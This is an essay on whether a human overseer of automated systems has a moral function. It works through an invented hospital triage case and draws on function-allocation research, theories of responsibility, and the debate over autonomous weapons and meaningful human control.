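# Whether the Human Role in Automated Systems Is a Moral Function in Its Own Right

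## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An automated system is one in which a machine makes, prepares or carries out decisions that people used to make. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, airlines to fly aircraft, and public agencies to pick out suspicious benefit claims. The organisations that run them often keep an overseer, a person whose job is to approve, watch, correct or stop these decisions.

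People who write about automation disagree about what the human overseer is for. Some think that decisions about people's lives need someone behind them who can act for moral reasons, and that the overseer fills this role. Others see the overseer as a safety measure, justified by preventing errors. A third, more suspicious group holds that organisations keep a person in place so that there is somebody to blame. A fourth assigns the moral duty to the organisation as a whole, with the overseer carrying a share of it. These groups use "in the loop", "oversight" and "responsible" in different senses, so the terms need to be defined before the argument begins.

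### The triage case

Hospitals already use software to look for sepsis and bleeding in the brain, as the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop*. The following case is invented but is close to that practice.

An emergency department uses a software tool to rank arriving patients by urgency, based on the complaint recorded at the desk and a few vital signs. A nurse oversees the queue on a screen and can move anyone up or down. If she does nothing, the order stands. A man comes in with stomach pain, and the tool places him near the bottom. The nurse has the ranking in front of her and leaves it unchanged. The man is having a heart attack, and he dies before a doctor reaches him. A correct ranking would have got him to a doctor in time.

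Other people were involved besides the nurse. A company built the tool, and managers bought it, chose how many nurses would watch it and decided what else those nurses would do on the same shift. The case leaves open how much the nurse could have learned about the man and how long she had to look.

Whether she failed at her job depends on what the job was, which is not obvious. If the hospital put her there to catch wrong rankings, an error rate measures her work, and a sufficiently accurate tool would make her unnecessary. But the hospital may have put her there because it owes a sick man a decision that some person can answer for, in which case she would still be needed even if the tool were more accurate.

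### Dividing the work

In engineering, function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Its usual starting point is a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) quotes the question Fitts and his colleagues began with: which functions should human operators perform, and which should machine elements? They answered with eleven comparisons between people and machines, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

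| People did better at | The machines of 1951 did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
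| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Judgment, the last entry in the human column, is there as part of a comparison between people and the machines of the day, not as an early argument for a moral role. Fitts and his co-authors added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. De Winter and Dodou state the rule that the list implies, which is to automate a function if the machine surpasses the human and otherwise leave it with the human. Under that rule, people keep the work of judging only as long as they judge better. De Winter and Dodou defend the list, but they grant that some of its entries may no longer hold, and they point out that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning into computers by the time they wrote. They also quote the psychologist James Reason, who drew out an awkward consequence in 1987. If someone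 can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and the person is left with the tasks that no one can describe exactly. A human role defined this way shrinks whenever the descriptions improve.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected such lists altogether. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They objected that the lists treat automation as substitution, as if a designer could move one task from a person to a machine without changing the person's other tasks. They argued that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They proposed asking how to make people and machines get along together instead of "who does what".

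The triage nurse is an example of what they meant. Before the hospital bought the tool, she spoke to each patient, looked at him, formed a view and ranked him. Now she compares the tool's list with whatever she can glimpse of the room. The tool took over the ranking and also changed the rest of her work. She gets less practice at telling who is seriously ill, and she has a task that nobody had before, noticing what the tool does not take in, such as that the man with stomach pain is grey and sweating.

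Fitts's group anticipated some of this. Their 1951 report, which De Winter and Dodou quote, urged "great caution" before assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. It also warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control, and it recommended active roles for human operators over passive ones. Fitts came to regret the list, and by 1962 he was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

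De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory and say it was never meant as a design manual. They argue that it predicts fairly well how automation has gone, with machines taking the routine work and people keeping diagnosis and planning, whereas the critics' talk of teamwork does not help a designer decide whether to automate a given function. That complaint is fair, because a hospital that buys a triage tool still has to decide who ranks the patients. But it does not answer Dekker and Woods's central point, which is about what happens to the person's work after the designer has decided. A hospital cannot leave the moral part of the nurse's old job with her, give the rest to the tool and assume that her part will go on as before.

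Crootof and colleagues find that lawmakers regularly make this assumption. They call it the MABA-MABA trap. A legislator worries about something algorithms do badly, adds a human who does it well, and overlooks that the human and the machine together form a new system with its own failures.

Recent work on function allocation uses ethics to limit who may take a task. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose that members of a team of humans and machines score one another on capability, predictability and integrity, and that tasks move between members as the scores change. The next best candidate takes over a task only if it is likely to stay within moral, ethical and legal limits. So far they have explored the idea with four simulated agents in a maze. They do not consider whether judging or answering for a decision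 might itself be one of the tasks.

### Gate and switch

"Human in the loop" comes from the same engineering world. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) trace the phrase to control systems of the 1950s, especially missile fire control, in which the human was a component of the control loop. They quote a 1954 paper by Birmingham and Taylor, who wanted the operator's contribution to be mathematically no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. Anderson and Fort, who would abandon the vocabulary, stress that the phrase had no ethical purpose and tabulate many later meanings, from a trainee inside a simulation to someone who trains an algorithm.

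Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, and define it in terms of causation. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The test for telling the two arrangements apart is whether the process would still produce decisions if the person were removed.

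By this test the triage nurse is on the loop, since the queue moves without her. If the hospital changed the software so that no ranking took effect until she clicked "confirm", she would be in the loop, even if she clicked every time without reading. An influential scale of automation from 2000 places these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux hold that the person's causal role changes in kind between those levels, which a scale of degrees cannot show.

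On Baum and Laux's account, when a person on the loop watches and does nothing, the watching makes no causal difference to that particular decision. They add that it still serves a purpose, because a vigilant overseer would have stepped in had the output been defective. In the triage case, though, the output was defective and the nurse did not step in. People will blame her for failing to act, but establishing that she ought to have acted requires a claim about her duties as well as an account of who caused what.

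Corrections from on the loop can come at three times, and Baum and Laux give each a name.

- Synchronous correction happens while the decision can still change. The nurse moves the man up the queue.
- Asynchronous correction comes after the decision has taken effect. A senior nurse reads the week's logs, sees that the tool underrates stomach pain and has the vendor adjust it.
- Anticipatory correction happens before the system runs. A committee lays down that no patient over fifty with pain in the chest or upper stomach may drop below a certain rank, and revises the rule as experience comes in.

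Synchronous and asynchronous correction differ in whether the decision has already taken effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If staff review a batch of decisions on Friday and release them on Saturday, the review is still synchronous. Only synchronous correction can change the ranking of this man on this evening, but anticipatory correction can reach cases that go by too fast for anyone to watch. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking. No driver can correct it in the moment, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand.

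Baum and Laux argue that holding one of these causal positions does not in itself give a person the capacity to oversee. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor what is happening, and can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. A person who must approve every output, but approves them all unread, is in the loop but does not oversee the system. Here, "overseer" has a wider sense and means anyone assigned to approve, watch, correct or stop a running system, whether or not that person is equipped to do so. Baum and Laux also point out that a clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to see danger the way the system represents it, even if she can override its priorities. Her corrections then draw on the same model she is supposed to check.

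They define an overseer by a single purpose, reducing risk. They say they do not commit to any theory of moral responsibility. A person could meet the definition and still have a purely technical job.

### Nine reasons for keeping a person

Crootof and colleagues write that lawmakers who require a human in a system rarely state what the human should accomplish. They list nine reasons a rule-maker might have for the requirement. The list is illustrative, and they note that one person often fills several roles at once. Shorter lists for weapons, by Paul Scharre and by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, explicitly include moral agency. The last column below, added for this report, sorts the nine reasons by the kind of duty each would give the person in the post.

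| Role | What the person is there for | Kind of duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit a decision to unusual circumstances, or counter bias | Technical, with a moral edge |
| Resilience | To take over or shut the system down when it fails | Technical |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Moral |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of those whom the decision affects | Moral |
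| Accountability | To answer for the outcome or bear liability for it | Moral if the person had real authority, otherwise neither |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something | Neither |
| Friction | To slow the system or its adoption | Technical |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Neither |
| Interface | To connect users with the system | Technical |

Correction is the reason with the clearest evidence behind it. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin to garnish their wages with no human involvement. A later audit put the error rate at 93 percent, compared with 44 percent for accusations that a human had reviewed. The cases were not randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect which ones reached a reviewer, and 44 percent is still very high. But people who defend human oversight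 as a safety measure have this sort of benefit in mind, and a sufficiently accurate system would remove the need for it.

Correction involves moral judgment as well as technical work. Correcting bias requires deciding which statistical differences are unjust, and fitting a decision to an individual requires judging when a general rule treats that person unfairly. Crootof and colleagues report that some people think only humans can make the second judgment. They do not endorse this claim, and they take no collective position on whether certain decisions should be made by people.

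The dignitary role has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, human involvement makes a decision more humane whatever the human does. In the weak form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human has to do something that keeps the decision from treating the person it affects as an object, such as hearing objections or considering the particulars of the case. But these duties already belong to the corrective, justificatory and accountability roles. If the weak form is right, dignity gives a reason to take those duties seriously but adds no new duty. The strong form would give the nurse a moral role merely for being present, though it is hard to see how that presence benefited the man who died.

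Justification has some experimental support, but it is ambiguous. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A person in the loop might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons they give are not the true ones. A hospital that wanted only that effect would be trying to influence how people see its decisions. The duty to justify is moral when the reasons offered are the ones that actually bear on the decision.

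Each role also calls for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but, Crootof and colleagues argue, does not need the ability to change them. Someone who is there to take on liability may only need to be present, without any power over the result. A hospital that hasn't decided which role it wants the nurse to fill cannot know whether it has equipped her for it.

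### What "responsible" means

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He had long been interested in the subject. Boxer, in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, counts eight essays and finds a full-scale treatment only in the last.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. The nurse has it from the start of her shift, before anything goes wrong. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. People, storms and faulty sensors can all have it, and the tool was causally responsible for the man's low ranking. Liability-responsibility means being properly open to blame, punishment or a claim for damages. Capacity-responsibility is the ordinary ability to understand what conduct is required and to act accordingly. A court considers this ability when it asks whether a defendant was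 in his right mind.

Arguments about overseers go wrong when someone switches between these senses of "responsible". "The nurse is responsible for the queue" is true as a statement about her role, because the hospital's rota gave her that duty. After the death, people use the same sentence to blame her. Whether that blame is fair depends on facts that the rota could not create.

Philosophers usually put those facts under two headings. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what was happening and what was at stake. The control condition is that the person could have made things go differently by acting differently. Hart's account of responsibility has similar conditions. Greenberg, in *What does it say about me?*, traces that account to the commonplace idea that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise, and divides these capacities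 into cognitive and volitional ones. Greenberg is writing about negligence, which shows why the knowledge condition must include what the person could reasonably have known. The nurse's ignorance does not excuse her if she never looked at the man because she was chatting, but it may if she never looked because the hospital had given her forty patients and a screen that showed only their ranks.

Neither condition involves the dispute about free will here, because the questions the nurse's case raises are everyday ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many everyday questions about responsibility, such as where a person's sphere of responsibility ends or whether someone is fit for a particular role, have little to do with that dispute.

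### Three questions

A role obligation is a duty a person has because of their position, as a doctor has duties to her own patients that a passer-by does not. Many role obligations, such as having to change a password on schedule, have no moral content of their own. A job in a system is a moral function if its duties are moral, such as judging, justifying and answering for a decision. The overseer's role is a moral function in its own right if it passes a test of three questions.

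1. What are the duties of the post, beyond making the system more accurate?
2. Would those duties remain if the machine decided better than the person?
3. Can a person in the post carry them out?

The test is this reference's own. None of the writers above proposes it, though each of its questions grows out of something they dispute.

Accuracy is a moral matter when lives depend on it, and a nurse who catches a wrong ranking does something good. But a smoke detector also saves lives, and nobody thinks it has a moral role. If only the result matters, anything that produces it will do, and a person has no special claim to the work. The human role is a moral function in its own right only if it fulfills a duty that the hospital would otherwise fail to meet, even if every patient ended up in the correct place in the queue.

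In the question about a better machine, "better" has to mean better by the measure the system was built to improve, which for triage is roughly how few patients are harmed by a wrong place in the queue. If it meant better in every respect, including explaining decisions and answering for them, the machine would by stipulation have taken over the moral duties too, and the question would already be settled. Under the narrower meaning, the question challenges anyone who thinks, as a reader of the Fitts list might, that judgment belongs to people because they are good at it. That argument fails once machines judge better, but an argument from what one person owes another may still hold.

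We ask whether a person can carry out the duties because a job description can list any duty, feasible or not. A post may fail this test for local reasons, such as too many patients or a screen that shows too little, and then whoever designed the post is responsible for fixing it. But if no person could do what the post demands, however well the hospital arranged the work, the moral function does not exist there, whatever the post is called on the rota.

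Suppose the triage tool improves until the nurse can no longer add anything to its rankings, and the hospital keeps her on to explain to patients and their families why somebody else went ahead of them. This duty is not about accuracy, and it remains even though the tool no longer needs her help with the rankings. She can perform it only if someone has given her a way to find out why the tool ranked patients as it did.

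## The view that the human is the system's moral agent

A nurse who stays on to explain rankings she can no longer improve does a job much like the one that writers on weapons have described for years. They see the person as the system's moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. The fullest versions of this view come from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Such a machine might take over the decision whether to kill someone.

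### Three jobs in one operator

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he separates three jobs that a weapon's operator does at once. As essential operator, the person performs a task the weapon needs to complete an attack, such as finding the target or steering. As moral agent, the person judges whether force is right in the circumstances. As fail-safe, the person watches for malfunctions and changes in the situation, and halts the attack if something goes wrong.

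One of his examples comes from the air war over Kosovo in 1999. An officer in an American jet was using the picture from a missile's nose to steer it toward what he took to be a Serbian radar. Seconds before impact the picture sharpened, he saw the outline of a church, and he steered the missile into an empty field. The officer acted as the essential operator when he steered the missile, as the moral agent when he saw that he ought to spare a church, and as the fail-safe when he broke off an attack that rested on bad information.

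Scharre proposes automating the essential operator's work wherever a machine does it better, which would free the person to judge and to watch. He calls the result "centaur warfighting". In a 2015 article for the defence website War on the Rocks, he modelled it on "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. He argued that machine intelligence is brittle, outdoing people at narrow tasks but failing badly outside them, so decisions that need judgment or creativity should stay with people.

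That reason loses force as machines become less brittle. Scharre (2017) has since set their limits aside, asking governments at the United Nations which decisions people should still make in war if every imaginable technology were available, and why. He returned to the question in an interview, *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), and explained that it is appealing because nobody knows what machines will be able to do in twenty years, but the human element should in principle stay the same. His question is nearly the same as asking whether the overseer's duties would remain if the machine made better decisions. He leaves the answer to states and experts.

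A story from Scharre's service in Afghanistan suggests that he is sympathetic to this view. A little girl came near his team's position, and the soldiers realised that she was scouting for the enemy. The laws of war allowed them to shoot her, but none of them considered it. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports him saying that a robot that followed those laws would have fired. Scharre asked how anyone could design a robot to know the difference between what is legal and what is right.

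The story is a good reason to think that a weapon's decisions need moral judgment on top of legal rules. It is weaker support for the claim that a human has to supply that judgment. If engineers built a machine that reliably held its fire in such cases, the girl would be just as safe. Scharre doubts that anyone could write down the rules in advance, and he may be right, but that is again a doubt about what machines can do.

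Automating the operator's job also may not free the person for the other two. The officer over Kosovo was studying the picture because he was steering by it. If the missile had steered itself, he might have been looking at something else when the church appeared. Dekker and Woods warned of this kind of side effect.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a further difficulty for weapons that would call a human operator whenever they met an ethical question they could not resolve. He argues that determining when to call would require the same capacity for ethical deliberation as answering the question. A commander can avoid the problem by having a person review every attack, but then the weapon loses much of the speed for which the military wanted it. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, doubt that humans will stay in charge. They expect AI to direct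 teams of people in important areas of fighting.

### Three arguments for three roles

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, derive the human role from moral and legal arguments rather than from what operators actually do. They start from "meaningful human control", which is roughly control strong enough that a weapon's behaviour responds to human reasons and a person can rightly bear responsibility for it. Most states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons support human control in some form but have not agreed on what it requires. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini take the three main arguments against autonomous weapons and ask what each would require of a person. In later work they call the resulting roles fail-safe actor, accountability attractor and moral agency enactor.

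The argument for the human as fail-safe actor rests on the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and take all feasible precautions. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would catch at once. So even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, it may still make some that a soldier would have prevented. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore doubt that an army that removes the soldier has taken all feasible precautions.

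Their argument for the accountability attractor comes from international criminal law, which generally punishes only people who acted with intent or knowledge. Israel's Harpy, for example, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, and in that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar up to a school. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime had a soldier chosen to do it, possibly no court could convict anyone. The commander did not foresee it, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who approved the weapon could each claim to have played only a limited part. Some writers would have the state pay compensation even if nobody was at fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation and punishment serve different purposes. Criminal law condemns a wrong on behalf of the international community by punishing individuals. They conclude that human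 control must be tight enough for a court to convict someone justly.

The argument for having a human act as "moral agency enactor" is based on human dignity. On this argument, decisions about the life, bodily integrity and property of people in an armed conflict must come from a moral agent, so they must be traceable to someone's intention. An artefact therefore cannot fill the role, no matter how good its decisions are.

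The last column of the table below extends these arguments to a machine that errs less than people do.

| Role | Supporting argument | With a machine that makes fewer errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-safe actor | The duties of distinction, proportion and precaution in the laws of war | Remains while people catch errors the machine misses, and ends when their interventions do more harm than good |
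| Accountability attractor | The need in criminal law for an individual who acted knowingly | Matters less often, but remains while a wrongful attack is possible |
| Moral agency enactor | The dignity of the people whom the decision affects | Remains in full, even with no errors |

The fail-safe actor is a safety measure that a better device could replace. Accountability is harder to classify. Even if attacks rarely go wrong, somebody should answer for those that do. But that person need not be the one watching the weapon. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues against Sparrow that the ordinary morality of war is enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. If so, a commander may answer for releasing the weapon, and accountability is no reason to keep a second person watching it.

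Of the three roles, only the moral agency enactor would still serve a purpose if the machine never made mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that human control must fulfil all three together, but the claim that the human role is moral in its own right depends mostly on the moral agency enactor, and therefore on the dignity argument.

Their rules for using weapons seem to support this. By default, a person must select the target, either unaided or from a program's list. States may agree on exceptions for particular weapons and settings. For instance, a program may choose and a person approve where planners have already picked the targets. For some defensive systems, it is enough for a person to be on the loop, with only a veto. Weapons that search for targets and attack them on their own, guided only by goals someone set at launch, fall outside meaningful control. In the 2019 report, a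 veto was enough for systems defending sites and vehicles with people in them. This was later narrowed to defences that attack only objects, such as incoming rockets. The change makes sense if dignity is the reason for the stricter forms of control, because a machine that shoots down a rocket is not deciding whether a person lives.

They also set conditions for the person's work to be more than nominal. Designers must give operators information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target, and armies must train operators to know where the system is likely to fail. Militaries have sometimes accepted drawbacks to keep a person choosing the target. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only find its own targets, which British forces considered incompatible with their rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version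 that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### The dignity argument, step by step

Sparrow gives the most careful version of the dignity argument. He bases it on "War and Massacre", an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel about why the rules of fighting hold even when breaking them would save lives.

1. Whatever we do to a person intentionally, we must aim at him as a subject, someone who could recognise himself as the object of our attitude.
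2. This holds in war too. If killing in war is ever permissible, it must be compatible with such a relationship between the killer and the killed.
3. A soldier who asks whether the man in his sights is a legitimate target stands in that relationship, because he grants that the man might have a right not to be attacked.
4. Only agents can stand in it.
5. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no agent is present at that point. In a sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies.
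6. The attack therefore disrespects the target, however reliably the weapon tells fighters from civilians.

None of the premises concerns accuracy, so a more accurate machine would not change the conclusion. The fifth step is the most open to objection, and Sparrow raises the objection himself. We could see the weapon as a tool that the officer who launches it uses to kill people. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and when a soldier lays a mine, its victims are not yet determined. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible between a commander and the people her robot kills. Sparrow answers that the more a weapon's admirers praise its capacity for complex decisions, the less it looks like a mere means of carrying out someone's intention. But he concedes that this answer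 needs a richer notion of autonomy than the one he started with, and that some of the weapons then in development probably had no agency at all.

He therefore relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes the enemy no further suffering. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than these differences. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. Sparrow reads this as a shared understanding that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for the value of that person's life. He admits that the appeal to convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

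This fallback gives the overseer a much smaller moral role than the original argument did. Conventions change, and people might stop finding machines disrespectful if they came to associate them with care and impartiality. The fallback also reintroduces a moral agent, since the objection is now to what the commander does. Adding an overseer would help only if people thought his presence changed what the attack expresses, and they might think so even if he did nothing.

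Sparrow has another argument that does not depend on convention. Nobody can justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Each civilian has a claim to protection that a favourable average does not satisfy, and we can demand full compliance from soldiers because they are able and free to comply. In the triage case, the dead man's family could make a similar objection if the hospital cited the tool's excellent error rate in its defence. The analogy is strongest if the hospital was negligent. If everyone took due care and the tool still made a rare mistake, the family has suffered a terrible loss, but it is less clear that anyone wronged them.

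Some critics reject the whole approach, including Heller (2023), who disputes that only humans can kill with dignity. Filler (2026), who wants to keep ethics and technical performance apart, has a different worry. He argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that abstaining does not keep a commander morally innocent if it means accepting foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, a commander who insists on human judgment has to be able to justify the extra deaths to the families of the dead. The dignity argument may still prevail, but it has to outweigh those deaths.

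Nagel's principle covers anything we do to a person intentionally, so it applies outside war. A hospital that puts a man low in the queue does something to him, though it does not aim to harm him. At most, the principle seems to require that someone there consider him as a person with a claim to be seen. A nurse meets that requirement if she looks at him and agrees with the tool's ranking, but not if she sees only forty ranks on a screen. In the second case, by this argument, her presence adds nothing.

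### Calculating and judging

The dignity argument depends on the premise that only human beings can be the right kind of agent. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, defended a version of this premise long before autonomous weapons were a practical concern. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its users' sentences back into questions. He was dismayed when some psychiatrists took it as a step toward automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished calculating from judging. Calculating means following explicit rules from inputs to a result, while judging draws on a person's values and what they have learned by living among other people.

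Weizenbaum made two claims about this distinction. The cautious one was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that need wisdom. Progress could make that claim obsolete. The bolder one was that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists even if they could. He granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions, but thought they would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

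Weizenbaum made the bolder claim that judgment should stay with people even if machines do it better, whereas the Fitts list gives each task to whichever does it better. He argued that some things can be understood only by someone who has lived a human life. A judge who sends a man to prison, for example, has some idea of what it is to be afraid, or to miss a child growing up. This argument is persuasive when the person affected by a decision wants someone to understand their situation. It is less persuasive for triage, where the man with stomach pain needed someone to notice a heart attack, and his family would hardly have refused a correct ranking just because a calculation had produced it.

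The Catholic Church has made the same premise explicit. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, states that only the human, not the machine, is truly a moral agent, one who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It concludes that people must be responsible for the decisions they make with AI, and says that decisions about medical treatment in particular should never be left to a machine. On weapons, it repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, Leo XIV complained that political and military leaders were shirking responsibility by leaving such decisions to machines.

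The note's view of the person rests on theology, which will not persuade readers who do not share it. But its two criteria for a moral agent, freedom and acceptance of the consequences, do not depend on theology, and secular philosophers use much the same ones. The criteria can therefore be used to test whether a machine is a moral agent.

### What machines can and cannot do morally

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that machines already meet part of the description of a moral agent. In *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022) she starts from James Moor's scale of four kinds of ethical agent. The first kind, such as a watch that reminds its owner of appointments, only has good or bad effects. The second, such as a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, has the moral value of safety built into its design. The third, an explicit ethical agent, recognises morally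 relevant information, processes it and acts on the result, much as a chess program does with the position on a board. The fourth, a full ethical agent, also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will.

Misselhorn thinks that machines can reach the explicit level. One of her examples is a prototype robot vacuum cleaner with an ethics module that takes the lives of small animals into account. Another is a care system for old people that would weigh a user's privacy against risks to their health as that user would. Someone may object that the programmers make these decisions. She replies that a chess program plays far better than its programmers, who cannot foresee or control its individual moves. A machine at the explicit level does not need real beliefs or desires, only internal states that serve the same function, which she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.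 She calls such a machine a functional moral agent.

If she is right, the claim that only humans can be moral agents is false of functional agents and, so far, true of full ones. This distinction matters for the role Amoroso and Tamburrini give humans. If enacting moral agency means recognising and responding to the morally relevant features of a case, a good enough machine could do it, and the human role would again depend on whether humans do it better than machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has designed an ethics module for weapons on roughly this assumption. It applies principles from the laws of war, and he expects that machines could one day obey those laws better than frightened or angry soldiers do.

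Misselhorn does not draw that conclusion, because she separates agency from responsibility. Functional agents lack free will and intentionality, so they bear no responsibility for what they do. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), she calls "agency without responsibility" the central mark of AI systems. She adds that the moral status of these systems depends on us, whereas a human would still be a moral agent even as the last one alive. If a chatbot for people in mental crisis kept running after humanity died out, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to read its output as an offer of help.

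The best reply on behalf of the human role is that recognising moral features is not the same as answering for a decision. The triage tool might take into account that a patient is a child, or confused, or alone, and print its reasons beside each rank. When the dead man's widow asks why he had to wait, the tool can produce a further explanation, which may be accurate. But she cannot blame the tool, and it cannot regret the ranking, apologise or be ashamed. If a person answers for the decision, she can dispute the reasons with someone who stands behind them and has something to lose if they were bad.

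Misselhorn offers a Kantian version of this view that does not depend on how accurate the machine is. Morality may be a practice among agents who make claims on one another and can reason together about them. Functional agents cannot take part in this practice, so handing moral decisions to them might damage it, even if that happens rarely. She also distinguishes trust from reliance. We feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but merely disappointed when a device does, because only the person was responsible to us.

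Some writers in this debate also appeal to the human capacity for mercy. Alex Leveringhaus argues that people, unlike machines, can refrain from a killing that the rules allow. He uses Michael Walzer's example of a soldier who cannot bring himself to shoot a naked enemy because he sees a fellow human being. Misselhorn objects that this freedom is not always valuable, since letting a bank robber escape with a hostage out of compassion for the robber would not be virtuous. If soldiers sometimes had a moral duty to kill, the freedom to hold back would have no value in those cases, so her own case against autonomous weapons rests on the claim that there is no such duty. Mercy also fits awkwardly with many civilian systems, such as triage, where a nurse who moves one patient up the queue out of pity makes others wait longer.

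Answerability is therefore the stronger ground, but a person can answer for a decision only if she had a real part in it. Arkin's design includes a "responsibility advisor", through which operators learn that they are morally responsible for an operation and confirm it with their name and duty number. One person can stop a killing that the system has selected, but needs a second person's approval to go ahead with one that the system has blocked. Misselhorn doubts that this makes the operator responsible, because people cannot stay alert for hours and then decide in seconds. The operator may also know nothing about the target except what the system reports, and has reason to defer to a system that has been through long quality control. She thinks it unfair that the operator should take full responsibility at the push of a button while the programmers, whose algorithms shaped the decision,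 take none.

### Whether the post can create a duty

Even if someone has to answer to the widow, it need not be the nurse at the screen. It could be the doctor who treats the patients or the manager who bought the tool. A natural reason for picking the nurse is that answering is her job. Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) examines whether a job can create a moral duty in this way. Hardimon defines role obligations as moral requirements that attach to an institutional role. The role's function determines what they are, and the role itself gives them force. People acquire many such obligations by accepting a role. A new doctor takes on a whole set of duties to her patients, including some that nobody listed for her beforehand.

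On this account, an overseer's post could create duties of its own. Someone who agrees to watch a triage tool takes on duties that nurses did not have before such tools existed. She should learn where the tool tends to go wrong, look at the patients as well as the screen, and refuse to confirm what she has not examined. These duties are moral because other people's lives depend on them, and she would wrong those people if she only pretended to perform them.

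But Hardimon's definition requires a function that determines the role's duties, and the lawmakers whom Crootof and colleagues studied seldom gave the overseer such a function. A doctor's role is to care for her patients' health, and she could work out much of what she owes them from that alone. A benefits clerk whose job description is only "human review" cannot tell whether she owes claimants a fresh judgment, an explanation or a quick check for typing errors.

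A doctor also has a profession behind her. Older colleagues taught her what good work looks like, and a licensing body can discipline her for bad work. Under a code that both she and her employer know, the patient's interests come before the hospital's convenience. If her employer asks for something that would harm a patient, she can refuse and cite the code. The clerk has no such support, because overseeing as such is not a profession with its own training and standards. An overseer who declines to approve decisions at the pace the employer sets may lose the job.

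The triage nurse is better placed than the clerk because her duty to look at a sick man and her standing to object come from nursing, and she had both before the hospital bought the tool. Military officers likewise bring their duties under the laws of war to any weapon they supervise. The most convincing examples for the moral agent view tend to involve people like these. They show that a professional's moral duties can persist inside an automated system, but not that an organisation can produce a moral agent by giving someone a screen and the title of overseer.

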